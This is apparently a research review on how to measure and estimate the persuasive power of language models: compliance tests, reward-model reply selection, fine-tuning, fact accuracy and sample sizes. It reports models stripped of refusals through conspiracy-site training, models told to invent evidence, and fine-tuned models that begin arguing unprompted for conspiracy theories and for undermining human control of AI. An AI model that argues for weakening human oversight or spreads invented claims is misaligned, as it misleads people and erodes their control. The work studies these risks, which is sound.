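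Write $E_1^{*}$ for the effect that the model would have, if it complied, on the people with whom it currently does not. With full compliance, the overall effect would be

$$E_{\text{full}} = c\,E_1 + (1-c)\,E_1^{*}.$$

Nobody can observe $E_1^{*}$ by prompting, because those conversations never took place. How much this matters again depends on the compliance rate. In the experiment with the truth instruction, the full effect is between 6.7 and 8.9 points if $E_1^{*}$ is between 0 and 15. For GPT-5.2, even assuming $E_1$ is 8.0, the same range for $E_1^{*}$ gives a full effect between 1.7 and 13.5.

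Costello and colleagues addressed part of this problem by working out, for the first three experiments, whether the model would have complied with the opposite instruction. They could then compare conversations in which it argued for a theory with those in which it argued against one but would have been willing to argue for it. With the truth instruction, the model was still about 3 points better at lowering belief than at raising it, so its refusals on some theories do not explain the whole gap.

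A study with a control group could use the same method. Each participant writes a short statement of their view before the conversation starts. The researchers send every statement to the model with the instruction to persuade, including those from the control group, whose members never see the reply. They then compare the two groups, using only participants whose statements got a compliant reply. Because participants were assigned at random, the difference between the groups is a sound estimate of the effect where the model is willing to argue. Sending each statement several times would be sensible, since a model may refuse once and comply the next time.

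This still leaves out the people with whom the model refuses. The first conspiracy experiment avoided this problem by using a model without safeguards, which complied with nearly everyone. Outside researchers normally cannot do the same with a new closed model, though developers can, and some test their own models without safeguards.

### The Attempt to Persuade Eval

Costello and colleagues judged compliance using a method from *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025). That paper's Attempt to Persuade Eval measures whether a model tries to persuade someone, whether or not it succeeds. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) explains that it would be unethical to test on real people how well a model recruits terrorists, but checking whether it will try requires no human participants.

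The test has 600 topics in six groups, ranging from harmless opinions, such as that cake is better than pie, through political controversies and conspiracy theories, to incitement to serious crimes. The model being tested is told to persuade someone of a statement. GPT-4o plays that person, whose initial belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale. The two usually exchange three rounds of messages. After each round, a second copy of GPT-4o judges whether the tested model's latest message was an attempt to persuade, and another model checks whether it was a refusal.

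A message can therefore be an attempt, a refusal, or neither, and the last category is easy to overlook. In the conspiracy experiment, GPT-5.2 refused outright in 15.6% of conversations, so a tester who counted only those as non-compliant would have put the compliance rate at 84.4%. The actual rate was 21.4%, because most of the time the model replied at length and argued for the other side.

Kowal and colleagues compared the automatic labels with those of three researchers, leaving out the obvious refusals. The labels matched the majority view in 84% of cases. Some of these matches would occur by chance, which a measure called Cohen's kappa takes into account:

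$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Their kappa was 0.66, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 53% of cases. The researchers did not always agree with each other either, so some messages are probably just ambiguous.

Labeling errors do more harm when compliance is rare. GPT-5.2 failed to comply in about 126 of its 160 or so conversations. If 5% of those were wrongly labeled compliant, the model would have refused or argued the other way in about 6 of the 34 conversations labeled compliant, lowering their average.

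The test cannot replace an experiment with people, because its labels don't measure how good an argument is. Kowal and colleagues asked models to persuade at different strengths and checked whether the evaluator could recover the strength they had asked for. For messages from GPT-4o, it was right 86% of the time with two levels, 58% with three, and 2% with 100. This may be partly because the models did not vary their persuasion as instructed. Whatever the cause, a high attempt rate shows only that a model will argue when prompted, since any argument counts as an attempt, however clumsy or brilliant.

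Willingness also changes from version to version. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the most harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90% of the time at its low reasoning setting and about 25% at its high setting, which gives the model more time to work through a reply. Removing two sentences from the prompt lowered a very high rate to 75%. A compliance rate, like a persuasive effect, is therefore specific to the model version, prompt and setting tested.

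Refusal rates from the test may not carry over to an experiment either. GPT-5.1 refused only 15 to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories, yet its successor, GPT-5.2, complied with Costello and colleagues' instruction in 21.4% of conversations. GPT-5.2 may be stricter in general, or it may have refused because the prompt allowed it to invent evidence. The experiment also used different theories, and real people wrote its opening messages.

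### Using compliance tests when planning an experiment

The test is still useful before an experiment. It is free to use, and a run through a provider's programming interface takes about 10 minutes. A group can replace the test's topics with the ones it plans to study, then try several prompts and settings to see which ones get the model to comply. It should use the exact model version planned for the experiment and opening messages that real people wrote, for example in a small pilot survey.

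Refusals should be a small problem for most political topics. In the 2025 tests, nearly every model complied with requests to argue about controversial issues, although the Claude models refused some. Hackenburg and colleagues found large effects from Claude on policy questions in 2026. If a pilot shows at least 95% compliance on road charges, an error of 10 points in the assumed effect of the remaining conversations changes $E_1$ by only about half a point, so the overall average measures the prompted model's persuasiveness well enough.

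If compliance is lower, the group can drop the topics on which a model refuses, but the result then covers only the remaining topics. It can also change the prompt until the model complies, but this may weaken the model's arguments, as the truth instruction did in the conspiracy experiment, while also lowering compliance. Because both changes affect what the group measures, it should settle the prompt and topics in the pilot, before it collects any opinion data, and use the same ones for every model it compares.

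The report should then give the overall effect, the compliance rate, and the separate averages with the number of conversations in each. With a compliance rate near 20%, even the most careful analysis will not produce a good estimate of what the model could do. The group can report that this version, with this prompt, mostly did not argue the assigned side, but it should leave the question of ability open.

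## Choosing among replies with a reward model

Researchers who cannot train a closed model can still choose among its replies. At each turn of a conversation, their software requests several candidate replies from the model, a reward model scores them, and the participant receives the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-$k$ selection, where $k$ is the number of candidates. It leaves the closed model's weights unchanged and needs only ordinary paid access.

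The main test of the method is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Selection increased the persuasive effect of open-weight Llama models by 2.32 percentage points (pp), but that of closed models by only 0.63 pp. A good prompt made closed models more persuasive than selection did. Detecting a gain as small as 0.63 pp takes more than 10,000 participants per group, which is more than most academic teams can recruit.

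### How the researchers trained the reward model

The researchers ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025 with British adults recruited through Prolific. The total of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once, and 42,357 different people took part. Each participant rated a policy on three 0 to 100 scales (whether they supported it, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences), and the researchers used the average of the three as the outcome. The studies covered 19 models and 707 political issues.

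Study 1 compared models without persuasion training and supplied the conversations used in later training. Study 2 tested selection on two Llama models and three OpenAI models. Study 3 tested it on four closed models, two of which were also in Study 2.

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service on 56,283 conversations from Study 1. They cut each conversation after every turn, so a conversation of seven turns produced seven partial ones. For each partial conversation, the model learned to predict how persuasive the whole conversation would be. It also learned to predict the participant's next message, whether the participant had given the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how they would later rate the conversation. The researchers added these extra predictions to keep the model from memorising quirks of the training data, and didn't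 use them to choose replies.

The task is hard because participants gave their final opinion only after the last reply. If someone moved 12 points over seven replies, the data don't show whether the third reply added to that change or reduced it. The reward model has to estimate each reply's effect by comparing many conversations.

The paper's main text describes the training data as conversations with GPT-4o, but the supplement describes it as the complete chat data from Study 1, which included fewer than 40,000 chats with GPT-4o. The reward model therefore also learned from replies by open-weight models, some of them very small. This may have made it better at telling a poor reply from a decent one than at ranking two good ones.

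The persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies at each turn in Study 2 and 20 in Study 3. The reward model scored them while the participant waited. In a random half of cases, it also received details about the participant, such as age, party and reasons for their initial view. Such tailoring added only 0.43 percentage points on average across all the methods the researchers tried.

### What selection added

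The table gives persuasive effects in percentage points against the control group.

| Study and model | Without selection | With selection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights (open-weight) | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Study 2: Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights (open-weight) | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| Study 2: GPT-3.5 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| Study 2: GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
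| Study 2: GPT-4.5 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| Study 3: GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Study 3: Grok-3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| Study 3: GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| Study 3: GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

The average gain on the Llama models was 2.32 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75). This average includes Llama versions that also had supervised fine-tuning, which by itself added almost nothing. When the reward model chose its replies, the smaller Llama was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

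For the closed models, the average change was −0.08 pp in Study 2 (−1.05 to 0.88) and +0.80 pp in Study 3 (0.33 to 1.26). The precision-weighted average of the two is 0.63 pp (0.21 to 1.05). Study 3 had more than four times as many participants in this comparison, so it accounts for about four fifths of the weight.

Study 2 is weak evidence that selection fails on closed models. Its confidence interval includes the Study 3 estimate, and a study of its size would detect a true gain of 0.63 pp only about one time in four. Dropouts complicate the result slightly. In Study 2, 4.1% of people talking to a closed model with selection left before giving a final rating, compared with 2.8% without selection. When the researchers counted everyone who left as having kept their original opinion, the combined gain fell to 0.56 pp.

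In Study 3, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were the most persuasive models before selection, and they also gained the most from it. This is evidence against the idea that closed models would gain less because they were already more persuasive and had less room to improve, but it is weak because the estimates for single models are imprecise.

### Prompts did more than selection

Each conversation used one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The basic prompt contained only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt contained instructions to lead with new facts, cite specific studies and build a logical case. It raised the average effect across the studies from 8.34 to 10.60 percentage points, a 27% increase.

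Study 3 allows the fairest comparison with selection, because all its models were closed. In the table, a claim is any statement a fact-checker could check.

| Prompt in Study 3 | Effect relative to the basic prompt (pp) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Free choice among the strategies | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Basic | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.80 | 6.9 |
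| Social norms | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Listening first, then arguing | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Changing the basic prompt to the information prompt increased persuasiveness about three and a half times as much as selection did in the same study, and it required no training. A group can use both methods, but if it tests selection with a mediocre prompt, its system may be less persuasive than if it had just written a better prompt.

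Prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues think the amount of information explains much of the difference between their conditions. But the social norms prompt produced about as many claims as the debate prompt and was still less persuasive than the basic one, so the kind of claim seems to matter too.

All candidates at a given turn followed the same prompt, so the reward model never chose between, for example, a factual reply and a story. The researchers think it would probably have done better with candidates from different prompts, which would have varied more. The fair comparison for that design would be with the information prompt alone, because a mixed set of candidates includes many from weaker prompts.

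### The cost in accuracy

The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. To check the method, two professional fact-checkers rated 198 messages, and their average ratings correlated at 0.84 with the model's.

Overall, 81% of claims counted as accurate, but the information prompt lowered the share. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it was 62% with the information prompt and 78% with other prompts. For GPT-4.5 in Study 3, the shares were 72% and 82%.

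*How do AI models persuade?*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, concludes that information prompts and reward models both systematically reduced accuracy, but its reward-model results don't support this for closed models. Choosing replies with a reward model clearly lowered the share of accurate claims on the Llama models, by 2.22 percentage points. On the closed models, the changes were −1.20 points in Study 2 and −0.30 points in Study 3, neither distinguishable from zero. Selection also had little effect on how persuasive the closed models were, so a version that made them more persuasive might still reduce accuracy more.

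It is less clear whether the false claims themselves persuaded people. AISI suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and use weaker material, which would make the errors a by-product of quantity. One part of Study 2 supports this explanation. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to invent evidence wherever that would persuade better, its share of accurate claims fell by another 2.5 pp compared with the information prompt, but its persuasive effect did not rise. The 2026 experiments with expert debaters gave evidence against the explanation, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The Study 2 result is more direct because the researchers assigned the instruction at random, though the instruction changed accuracy only slightly and the result covers one open-weight model.

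A group that uses selection should therefore check the claims in the replies it sends. It could also lower a candidate reply's score for each false claim, though this might make the chosen replies less persuasive.

### Why uniform replies leave little to select

Suppose that the replies a model might give at one point in a conversation differ in how far they would move the participant, and that these effects follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $r$ be the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true effects. With $r = 1$ the reward model always finds the best candidate, and with $r = 0$ it might as well pick at random. The expected gain over sending a single random reply is

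$$G = r\,\sigma\,m_k,$$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20.

The formula follows from two steps. On average, the highest score among $k$ candidates is $m_k$ standard deviations above the mean score. But part of a high score is luck, so a reply whose score is $z$ standard deviations above the mean has a true effect only $r\sigma z$ above the mean.

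Suppose $r$ is 0.3. If replies vary with a standard deviation of 2 pp, choosing the best of 20 gains about 1.1 pp. If the standard deviation is 0.5 pp, the same procedure gains less than 0.3 pp, because the candidates are nearly equally good.

In a real conversation the reward model makes a new choice at every turn, and each choice affects what the participant writes next, so the formula is only a rough guide to a whole conversation. Treating each conversation as a single choice still gives a useful comparison. The Llama result implies that $r\sigma$ was about $2.32/1.63 = 1.42$ pp. The Study 3 result implies that it was about $0.80/1.87 = 0.43$ pp for the closed models, less than a third as large.

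Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training makes a model's replies more consistent, which would mean a smaller $\sigma$. The reward model could also have been worse at judging the closed models' replies, which would mean a smaller $r$. The researchers measured how much the scores varied for each model, but this can't separate the two explanations. If the scores are well-calibrated predictions of the effect, their standard deviation equals $r\sigma$, so they would vary little whether the replies were similarly persuasive or the reward model was poor at predicting which were better.

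The expected gain grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 12 to 20 raises it by about 15%, which doesn't explain why Study 3 found a gain and Study 2 did not. Doubling the Study 3 gain would take roughly 6,000 candidates at every turn, even if the normal distribution still held for such rare replies.

### Why selection does not show what training could do

Selection can only pick from replies the model already writes. If the model gives a certain reply with probability $p$, the chance that it appears among $k$ candidates is at most $kp$. With 20 candidates, a reply the model would write once in a million attempts reaches a participant at most 20 times in a million, however highly the reward model scores it. Training has no such limit and can turn a very rare reply into the usual one.

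The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the overall shift from the original model. Take every reply that selection might send, divide its new probability by its old one, take the logarithm, and average the results over the replies sent. For best-of-$k$ selection, this is at most

$$D_{\text{KL}} \le \ln k - \frac{k-1}{k},$$

which is 1.57 for 12 candidates and 2.05 for 20. To see where the bound comes from, rank all possible replies by score from 0 to 1 and call the rank $u$. A random reply is equally likely to have any rank, whereas the best of $k$ has rank $u$ with density $k u^{k-1}$. If no two replies have the same score, averaging the logarithm of that density gives the right-hand side exactly:

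$$\int_0^1 k u^{k-1} \ln\!\big(k u^{k-1}\big)\,du = \ln k - \frac{k-1}{k}.$$

The bound applies to each turn separately, so the shift can add up over a conversation. But every reply still comes from the original model's candidates, so participants will hardly ever see a line of argument that the model almost never starts by itself.

The 0.63 pp gain is therefore a lower bound on what persuasion training of any kind could add to these models. The maximum may be much higher, though training can also give disappointing results, as supervised fine-tuning did on Llama.

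### Which closed models the researchers could have trained

Hackenburg and colleagues write that supervised fine-tuning was infeasible because many of the leading models they tested were closed. Their glossary goes further and defines proprietary models as ones that "could not be fine-tuned", but their own reward model was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, which is also proprietary.

The selection tests used five closed models, counting the two versions of GPT-4o separately. OpenAI offered fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so customers could in principle fine-tune at least these two. No public fine-tuning service is known for GPT-4.5, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o or Grok-3. The word "many" is therefore accurate, but the glossary's definition is incorrect.

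Both the supplement and the glossary say the researchers used closed models out of the box because they could not fine-tune them. The supplement doesn't explain why they couldn't fine-tune the two models that OpenAI's service offered for training. The researchers may have wanted to treat all the closed models alike. By the time Study 3 began, a week after Study 2 ended, they may also have seen how little supervised fine-tuning had done for Llama. OpenAI's data checks are a less likely obstacle, since the service had already accepted a training file made from tens of thousands of persuasive conversations. This suggests that others might be able to upload such data too, although a team from a government institute may have had permission that others would not get.

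The study therefore doesn't compare selection with supervised fine-tuning on the same version of GPT-4o, although that comparison was probably possible. Some of Microsoft's existing customers may still be able to run it, but OpenAI's wind-down of fine-tuning prevents nearly everyone else from doing so.

### Using the method without OpenAI's service

The original reward model will stop working when OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o in January 2027, unless the researchers have arranged to keep it running. Researchers can still use the method, because the reward model and the persuading model can be different. In the study, a reward model built on GPT-4o chose among replies from Llama and Grok-3. A group could train an open-weight reward model, run it on its own machines, and use it to choose among replies from any closed model it can prompt. It is unknown whether an open-weight model would predict opinion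 change as well as GPT-4o.

Getting the training data is harder. For privacy reasons, the researchers have not published the raw conversations, so a new group would probably have to collect its own. Collecting 56,283 conversations at $3 each would cost about $169,000. A smaller set might be enough, but the reward model would probably be less accurate. If a closed model wrote the replies in those conversations, the provider's rules on training with its output also apply here.

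Running the system costs more than an ordinary chat, but not prohibitively so. For a seven-turn conversation with 12 candidate replies per turn, each 250 tokens long, writing the candidates would cost about 35 cents if the provider charges for the input only once per turn. Scoring them at the same token prices would cost about 50 cents. These figures use the same message lengths and 2024 prices as the earlier cost estimate. The interface also has to produce and score all the candidates fast enough that participants don't notice a long pause.

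### How many participants a test needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a gain of $\delta$ from selection at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed per group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,s^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,s^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of final ratings after adjusting for the initial ones. The table uses a cautious value of 20 points, and also 16 points, which is about what the standard errors in the 2025 study imply.

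| Gain to detect | People per group, $s = 20$ | People per group, $s = 16$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 pp (selection, closed models combined) | 15,800 | 10,100 |
| 0.80 pp (selection, Study 3) | 9,800 | 6,300 |
| 2.32 pp (selection, Llama) | 1,170 | 750 |
| 2.81 pp (information prompt, Study 3) | 800 | 510 |

The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain to be detected, so detecting a gain about a quarter as large takes more than 13 times as many people. At $3 per person, two groups of 15,800 would cost about $95,000. Even Study 3, with about 8,900 people in each group of this comparison, had an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if it was about 0.67 percentage points or more.

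A smaller study will probably miss the gain, and will exaggerate the gain if it does find one. With 500 people per group and a standard deviation of 20 points, an estimate has to reach about 2.5 pp to be statistically significant. If the true gain is 0.63 pp, every significant positive estimate will be at least about four times the true gain.

A small team would do better to start with prompts, because it could detect a difference like the one in Study 3 with about 800 people per group. Before testing selection on people, it can generate 20 candidate replies to each of a few hundred messages from earlier conversations and check how much the reward model's scores vary among them. If the reward model is well calibrated and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 pp, choosing the best of 20 should gain about 0.2 pp at that turn. Even if these gains added up over seven turns, the total would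 be about 1.3 pp, and detecting it would take about 3,700 people per group.

Several teams could also combine their results if they agreed to use the same model version, prompt and reward model, and all finished before the provider withdrew the model. With 1,000 people per group, a single team's 95% confidence interval would extend about 1.75 pp in each direction, so an estimate of zero would still rule out a gain as large as Llama's, but not one of 0.63 pp.

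## Training an open-weight model as a stand-in

Researchers can train an open-weight model with any method they like, test every version on people, and keep the weights so others can repeat the experiment. A group that wants to know how persuasion training would affect a closed model can therefore train an open-weight stand-in and infer the answer from the results.

The evidence so far supports only modest inferences of this kind. One large experiment found no reliable gain from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and a smaller one found a moderate gain that may have little to do with persuasive skill. Choosing replies with a reward model helped open-weight models much more than closed ones.

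### Two results on supervised fine-tuning

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 405 billion weights, on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations. They compared these models with versions trained for general conversation on 100,000 public dialogues, but not for persuasion. SFT added 0.26 percentage points (pp) to the persuasive effect (p = .230), which implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.7 pp. A gain of 1 pp or more is therefore unlikely for these models and this data.

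Training on the dialogues raised the models' share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points, but it didn't make the models noticeably more persuasive.

Dalmiere and colleagues reported a gain in October 2026. They randomly assigned 835 American adults to five groups, who read short texts on ten issues, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Participants rated their agreement before and after each text. Three groups read texts from successive versions of a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. The researchers had first trained the model on conspiracy websites to stop it from refusing requests.

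| Source of the texts | Participants | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 156 | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 164 | 0.103 |
| The same model after persuasive SFT | 175 | 0.178 |
| The same model after SFT and preference optimisation | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

The paper's description of the rating scale doesn't include its endpoints, so these changes can't be converted into percentage points. Dalmiere and colleagues instead report Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For SFT it is

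$$d = \frac{0.178 - 0.103}{0.254} \approx 0.30,$$

which is statistically significant (p = .006). With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.51.

Preference optimisation added almost nothing to this (d = 0.03), but the interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.24, so a useful gain is still possible. The preference pairs also came from the same arguments as the SFT data, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. The result is therefore only weak evidence against preference optimisation in general.

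### Why the results differ

| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Dalmiere and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3.1 (8 and 405 billion weights), tuned for conversation | Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), modified to refuse less, then trained on conspiracy websites |
| SFT data | Dialogues selected because they had changed opinions | Written arguments for given claims, not selected for success |
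| Format | Conversation on one issue | Ten texts, adapted to the reader's profile |
| Compared with | A conversational model without persuasion training | The conspiracy-trained model |
| Result of SFT | +0.26 pp, p = .230 | d = 0.30, p = .006 |

The comparison group probably explains much of the difference. Conspiracy training had taught the Llama model to continue the title of a web page with its text. The persuasive SFT then taught it to turn a claim into an argument, as the experiment required, so some of the gain may come from learning the task. Hackenburg and colleagues started with models that could already hold a conversation and argue when told to, so their models had less to gain in this way.

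An earlier experiment shows how much completing the task matters. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, tested single messages from 24 models on 25,982 Americans. They scored each message from 0 to 3 on whether it was legible, on topic and on the assigned side. They estimated that models averaging 2 or less persuaded nobody. Larger models were more persuasive, but once they adjusted for this score, size no longer reliably predicted persuasiveness. Dalmiere and colleagues did not report such a score for their texts. When choosing training settings, they had another model, DeepSeek-V3, label outputs as coherent or gibberish, which would catch nonsense but not necessarily a rambling or off-target argument.

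The results from different training data are consistent with this explanation. Training on dialogues that Hackenburg and colleagues had selected for success produced no reliable gain, but training on arguments not selected for success did. If SFT mainly teaches the form of an argument, selecting the best examples would add little.

The results also look further apart than they are because the two measures differ. Dalmiere and colleagues averaged each person's changes over ten issues, which cancels some of the noise and so raises $d$ by shrinking the standard deviation. If a person's ten changes were independent, a $d$ of 0.30 for the average would correspond to about 0.09 for a single issue, or roughly 1.5 pp with the standard deviation of 16 points implied by the 2025 study. The low end of the confidence interval would correspond to about 0.4 pp, which is compatible with the 2025 result.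 But the changes are probably correlated, so the gain was probably larger than this calculation suggests.

### How far to trust the smaller study

Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their study, which they say was an oversight. They report that they chose their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, but readers can't check this against a public record.

The planned analysis also assumed that training would have the same effect whatever a person's initial opinion, and that the errors would be normally distributed with equal spread. The data violated all three assumptions. This weakens the main SFT result only to a limited extent, because the two groups being compared had similar standard deviations and more than 160 people each.

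The GPT-4 result is more worrying because GPT-4 had a persuasive prompt and the reader's profile, yet its texts moved people no more than a single sentence stating the claim. In the 2024 experiment, a message from a language model of average size moved opinions by 5.77 percentage points. Either the GPT-4 texts were unusually weak or the new experiment missed ordinary persuasive effects. In both cases, it does not show that a trained 8-billion-weight Llama is generally more persuasive than GPT-4.

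A supplementary analysis adds to the doubt. It estimates GPT-4's advantage over the neutral text as 0.096, 0.127 and 0.151 for people with low, medium and high initial agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the two groups' almost identical average changes. The data are public, so another team could check these figures.

Together, the two experiments show that SFT can fix a model that argues badly, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes one that already argues competently much more persuasive.

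### Training without measuring people's opinions

Reinforcement fine-tuning may do more than SFT, because the model can find arguments that aren't in any dataset. But scoring every attempt with real people is expensive. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used a language model instead. A Llama model with 3 billion weights wrote arguments for a claim, and a second with 8 billion weights rated the claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The reward depended on how far the second model's rating had shifted towards support.

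After training, the small model's average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. It also improved against two models it had not trained with, from 1.34 to 1.67 points with Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to 0.86 with Qwen2.5-7B, so it had learned more than how to exploit one audience.

But the experiment didn't measure whether any person's opinion changed. Cheng and You recruited 45 people only to judge whether the simulated audience had reacted plausibly in 149 transcripts. The choice of audience model also mattered more than the training. Before training, the small model shifted Mistral by 1.34 points and Llama by only 0.21, so it isn't clear which of them, if either, responds like a person. A group could use such training to produce a candidate model cheaply, then test it on people in an ordinary experiment with a control group.

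Persuasion training can also change what a model does when nobody asks it to persuade. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on arguments about harmless topics, after removing 280 deceptive arguments from a set of 1,294. They then gave it messages from simulated users who doubted some claim, but did not instruct it to persuade. A model judged whether the fine-tuned model's first reply argued for the claim.

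| Topic of the claim | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinion | 59% | 72% |
| Political controversy | 78% | 77% |
| Conspiracy theory | 23% | 59% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Serious harm to others | 0% | 4% |

These percentages measure attempts, so they don't show whether the trained model would change more minds, but they are a good reason for a group to measure compliance again after training. A model trained on harmless arguments may also start defending conspiracy theories, which would put participants at risk. Chang and colleagues' test is a sensible check before anyone talks to the trained model.

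### What the inference assumes

A group can already measure how persuasive a closed model is as sold, $E_C$, by prompting it. What it lacks is the gain $G_C$ that training would add. The inference borrows the gain $G_S$ measured on the stand-in:

$$\hat{E}_{C,\text{trained}} = E_C + G_S.$$

The error is $G_S - G_C$ plus the sampling errors of the two measurements. Transferring only the gain is better than transferring the stand-in's whole effect, because any difference between the untrained models then doesn't add to the error.

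For the gain to carry over, the stand-in should have about the same general ability as the closed model and respond to training in the same way. Differences in the two models' earlier post-training must also have little effect.

### General ability

The assumption of similar ability is the easiest to defend. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). An earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

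The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate it by almost a factor of two. On a test of assembling furniture from photographs, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

Even so, an open-weight model may be closer in capability to the strongest closed models than the closed models that outsiders can train are. On the ECI, GPT-6 Astra scores 167, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6, and GPT-4.1 scores 137.6. A group that trains GPT-4.1 to learn about GPT-6 Astra is also relying on a stand-in, one that is less capable than Kimi K2.6.

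However, general ability is a poor guide to persuasiveness. In the 2024 experiment, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a far smaller model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found a similar mismatch among closed models in conversation. Grok 4 scores about 10 ECI points above GPT-4.1, but the two were about equally persuasive. Grok 4 raised the share of participants who supported the chatbot's side by 18.8 percentage points on immigration and 12.7 on the minimum wage, while GPT-4.1 raised it by 19.0 and 11.7.

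The contrast is even sharper with simulated audiences. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (2026)*, GPT-5.2 shifted other models' opinions the least and Gemini 3 Pro was among the models that shifted them the most, though their ECI scores differ by only 0.3 points. GPT-5.2 may have been less willing to argue, and the test involved no people, but a matching ECI score is clearly not enough to show that two models are equally persuasive.

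### Response to training

The best test of whether open-weight and closed models respond alike is the reward-model comparison in the 2025 study. The gain was 2.32 pp for open-weight models and 0.63 pp for closed ones, so a prediction based on the open-weight models would have been nearly four times the actual figure. The reward model selected among responses and didn't change any weights, so the effects of direct training might transfer better or worse. Nobody has published a comparison of the same persuasive SFT on an open-weight and a closed model.

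Even a prompt can make one model more persuasive and another less. Chen and colleagues used the information prompt that had worked best in the 2025 study. GPT-4.1 raised the share of people on its side by 17.1 percentage points with a plain instruction to persuade, but by only 12.7 with the information prompt. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 did slightly better with the information prompt. If a few paragraphs of instructions can affect models so differently, there is little reason to assume that thousands of training dialogues would help two models equally.

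Open-weight models can also differ from each other in how they respond to the same training. When researchers trained 12 of them on the same insecure code, only two reliably became misaligned. So if fine-tuning makes a Llama model more persuasive, the same training may not do so for a Qwen model, let alone a closed one.

### Earlier post-training

The 2025 study gives the strongest reason to doubt that earlier post-training can be ignored. Hackenburg and colleagues related persuasive effect $E$ to the amount of computation $C$ used in pre-training:

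$$E = a + b\,\log_{10} C.$$

Here $b$ is the gain in percentage points (pp) from ten times as much computation. Among open-weight models that the researchers had tuned for conversation in the same way, $b$ was 1.83 pp (1.42 to 2.25). Among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways, $b$ was 0.32 pp (−1.18 to 1.85), an estimate too uncertain to show any effect of size.

The slope is smaller for commercial models, so a group can't use the slope from uniformly tuned models to predict how persuasive a commercial model will be. The smaller slope doesn't prove that size stops mattering in commercial models, because there were few of them, their computation figures are outside estimates, and each developer post-trains differently.

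Two versions of GPT-4o show how large the effect of post-training can be. The researchers believed the versions differed only in post-training, and in a direct comparison the March 2025 version was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. At 1.83 points per tenfold increase in computation, a developer would need about 80 times as much computation to get the same gain from a larger model.

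The largest Llama model would have looked like a reasonable stand-in for GPT-4o until OpenAI changed GPT-4o's post-training. The two models used almost the same amount of computation, according to the study's estimates. Without persuasion training, Llama's effect was 7.64 pp, fairly close to the 8.55 pp of the August version of GPT-4o in the same experiment. The March version, with the new post-training, reached 11.76 pp in the next experiment.

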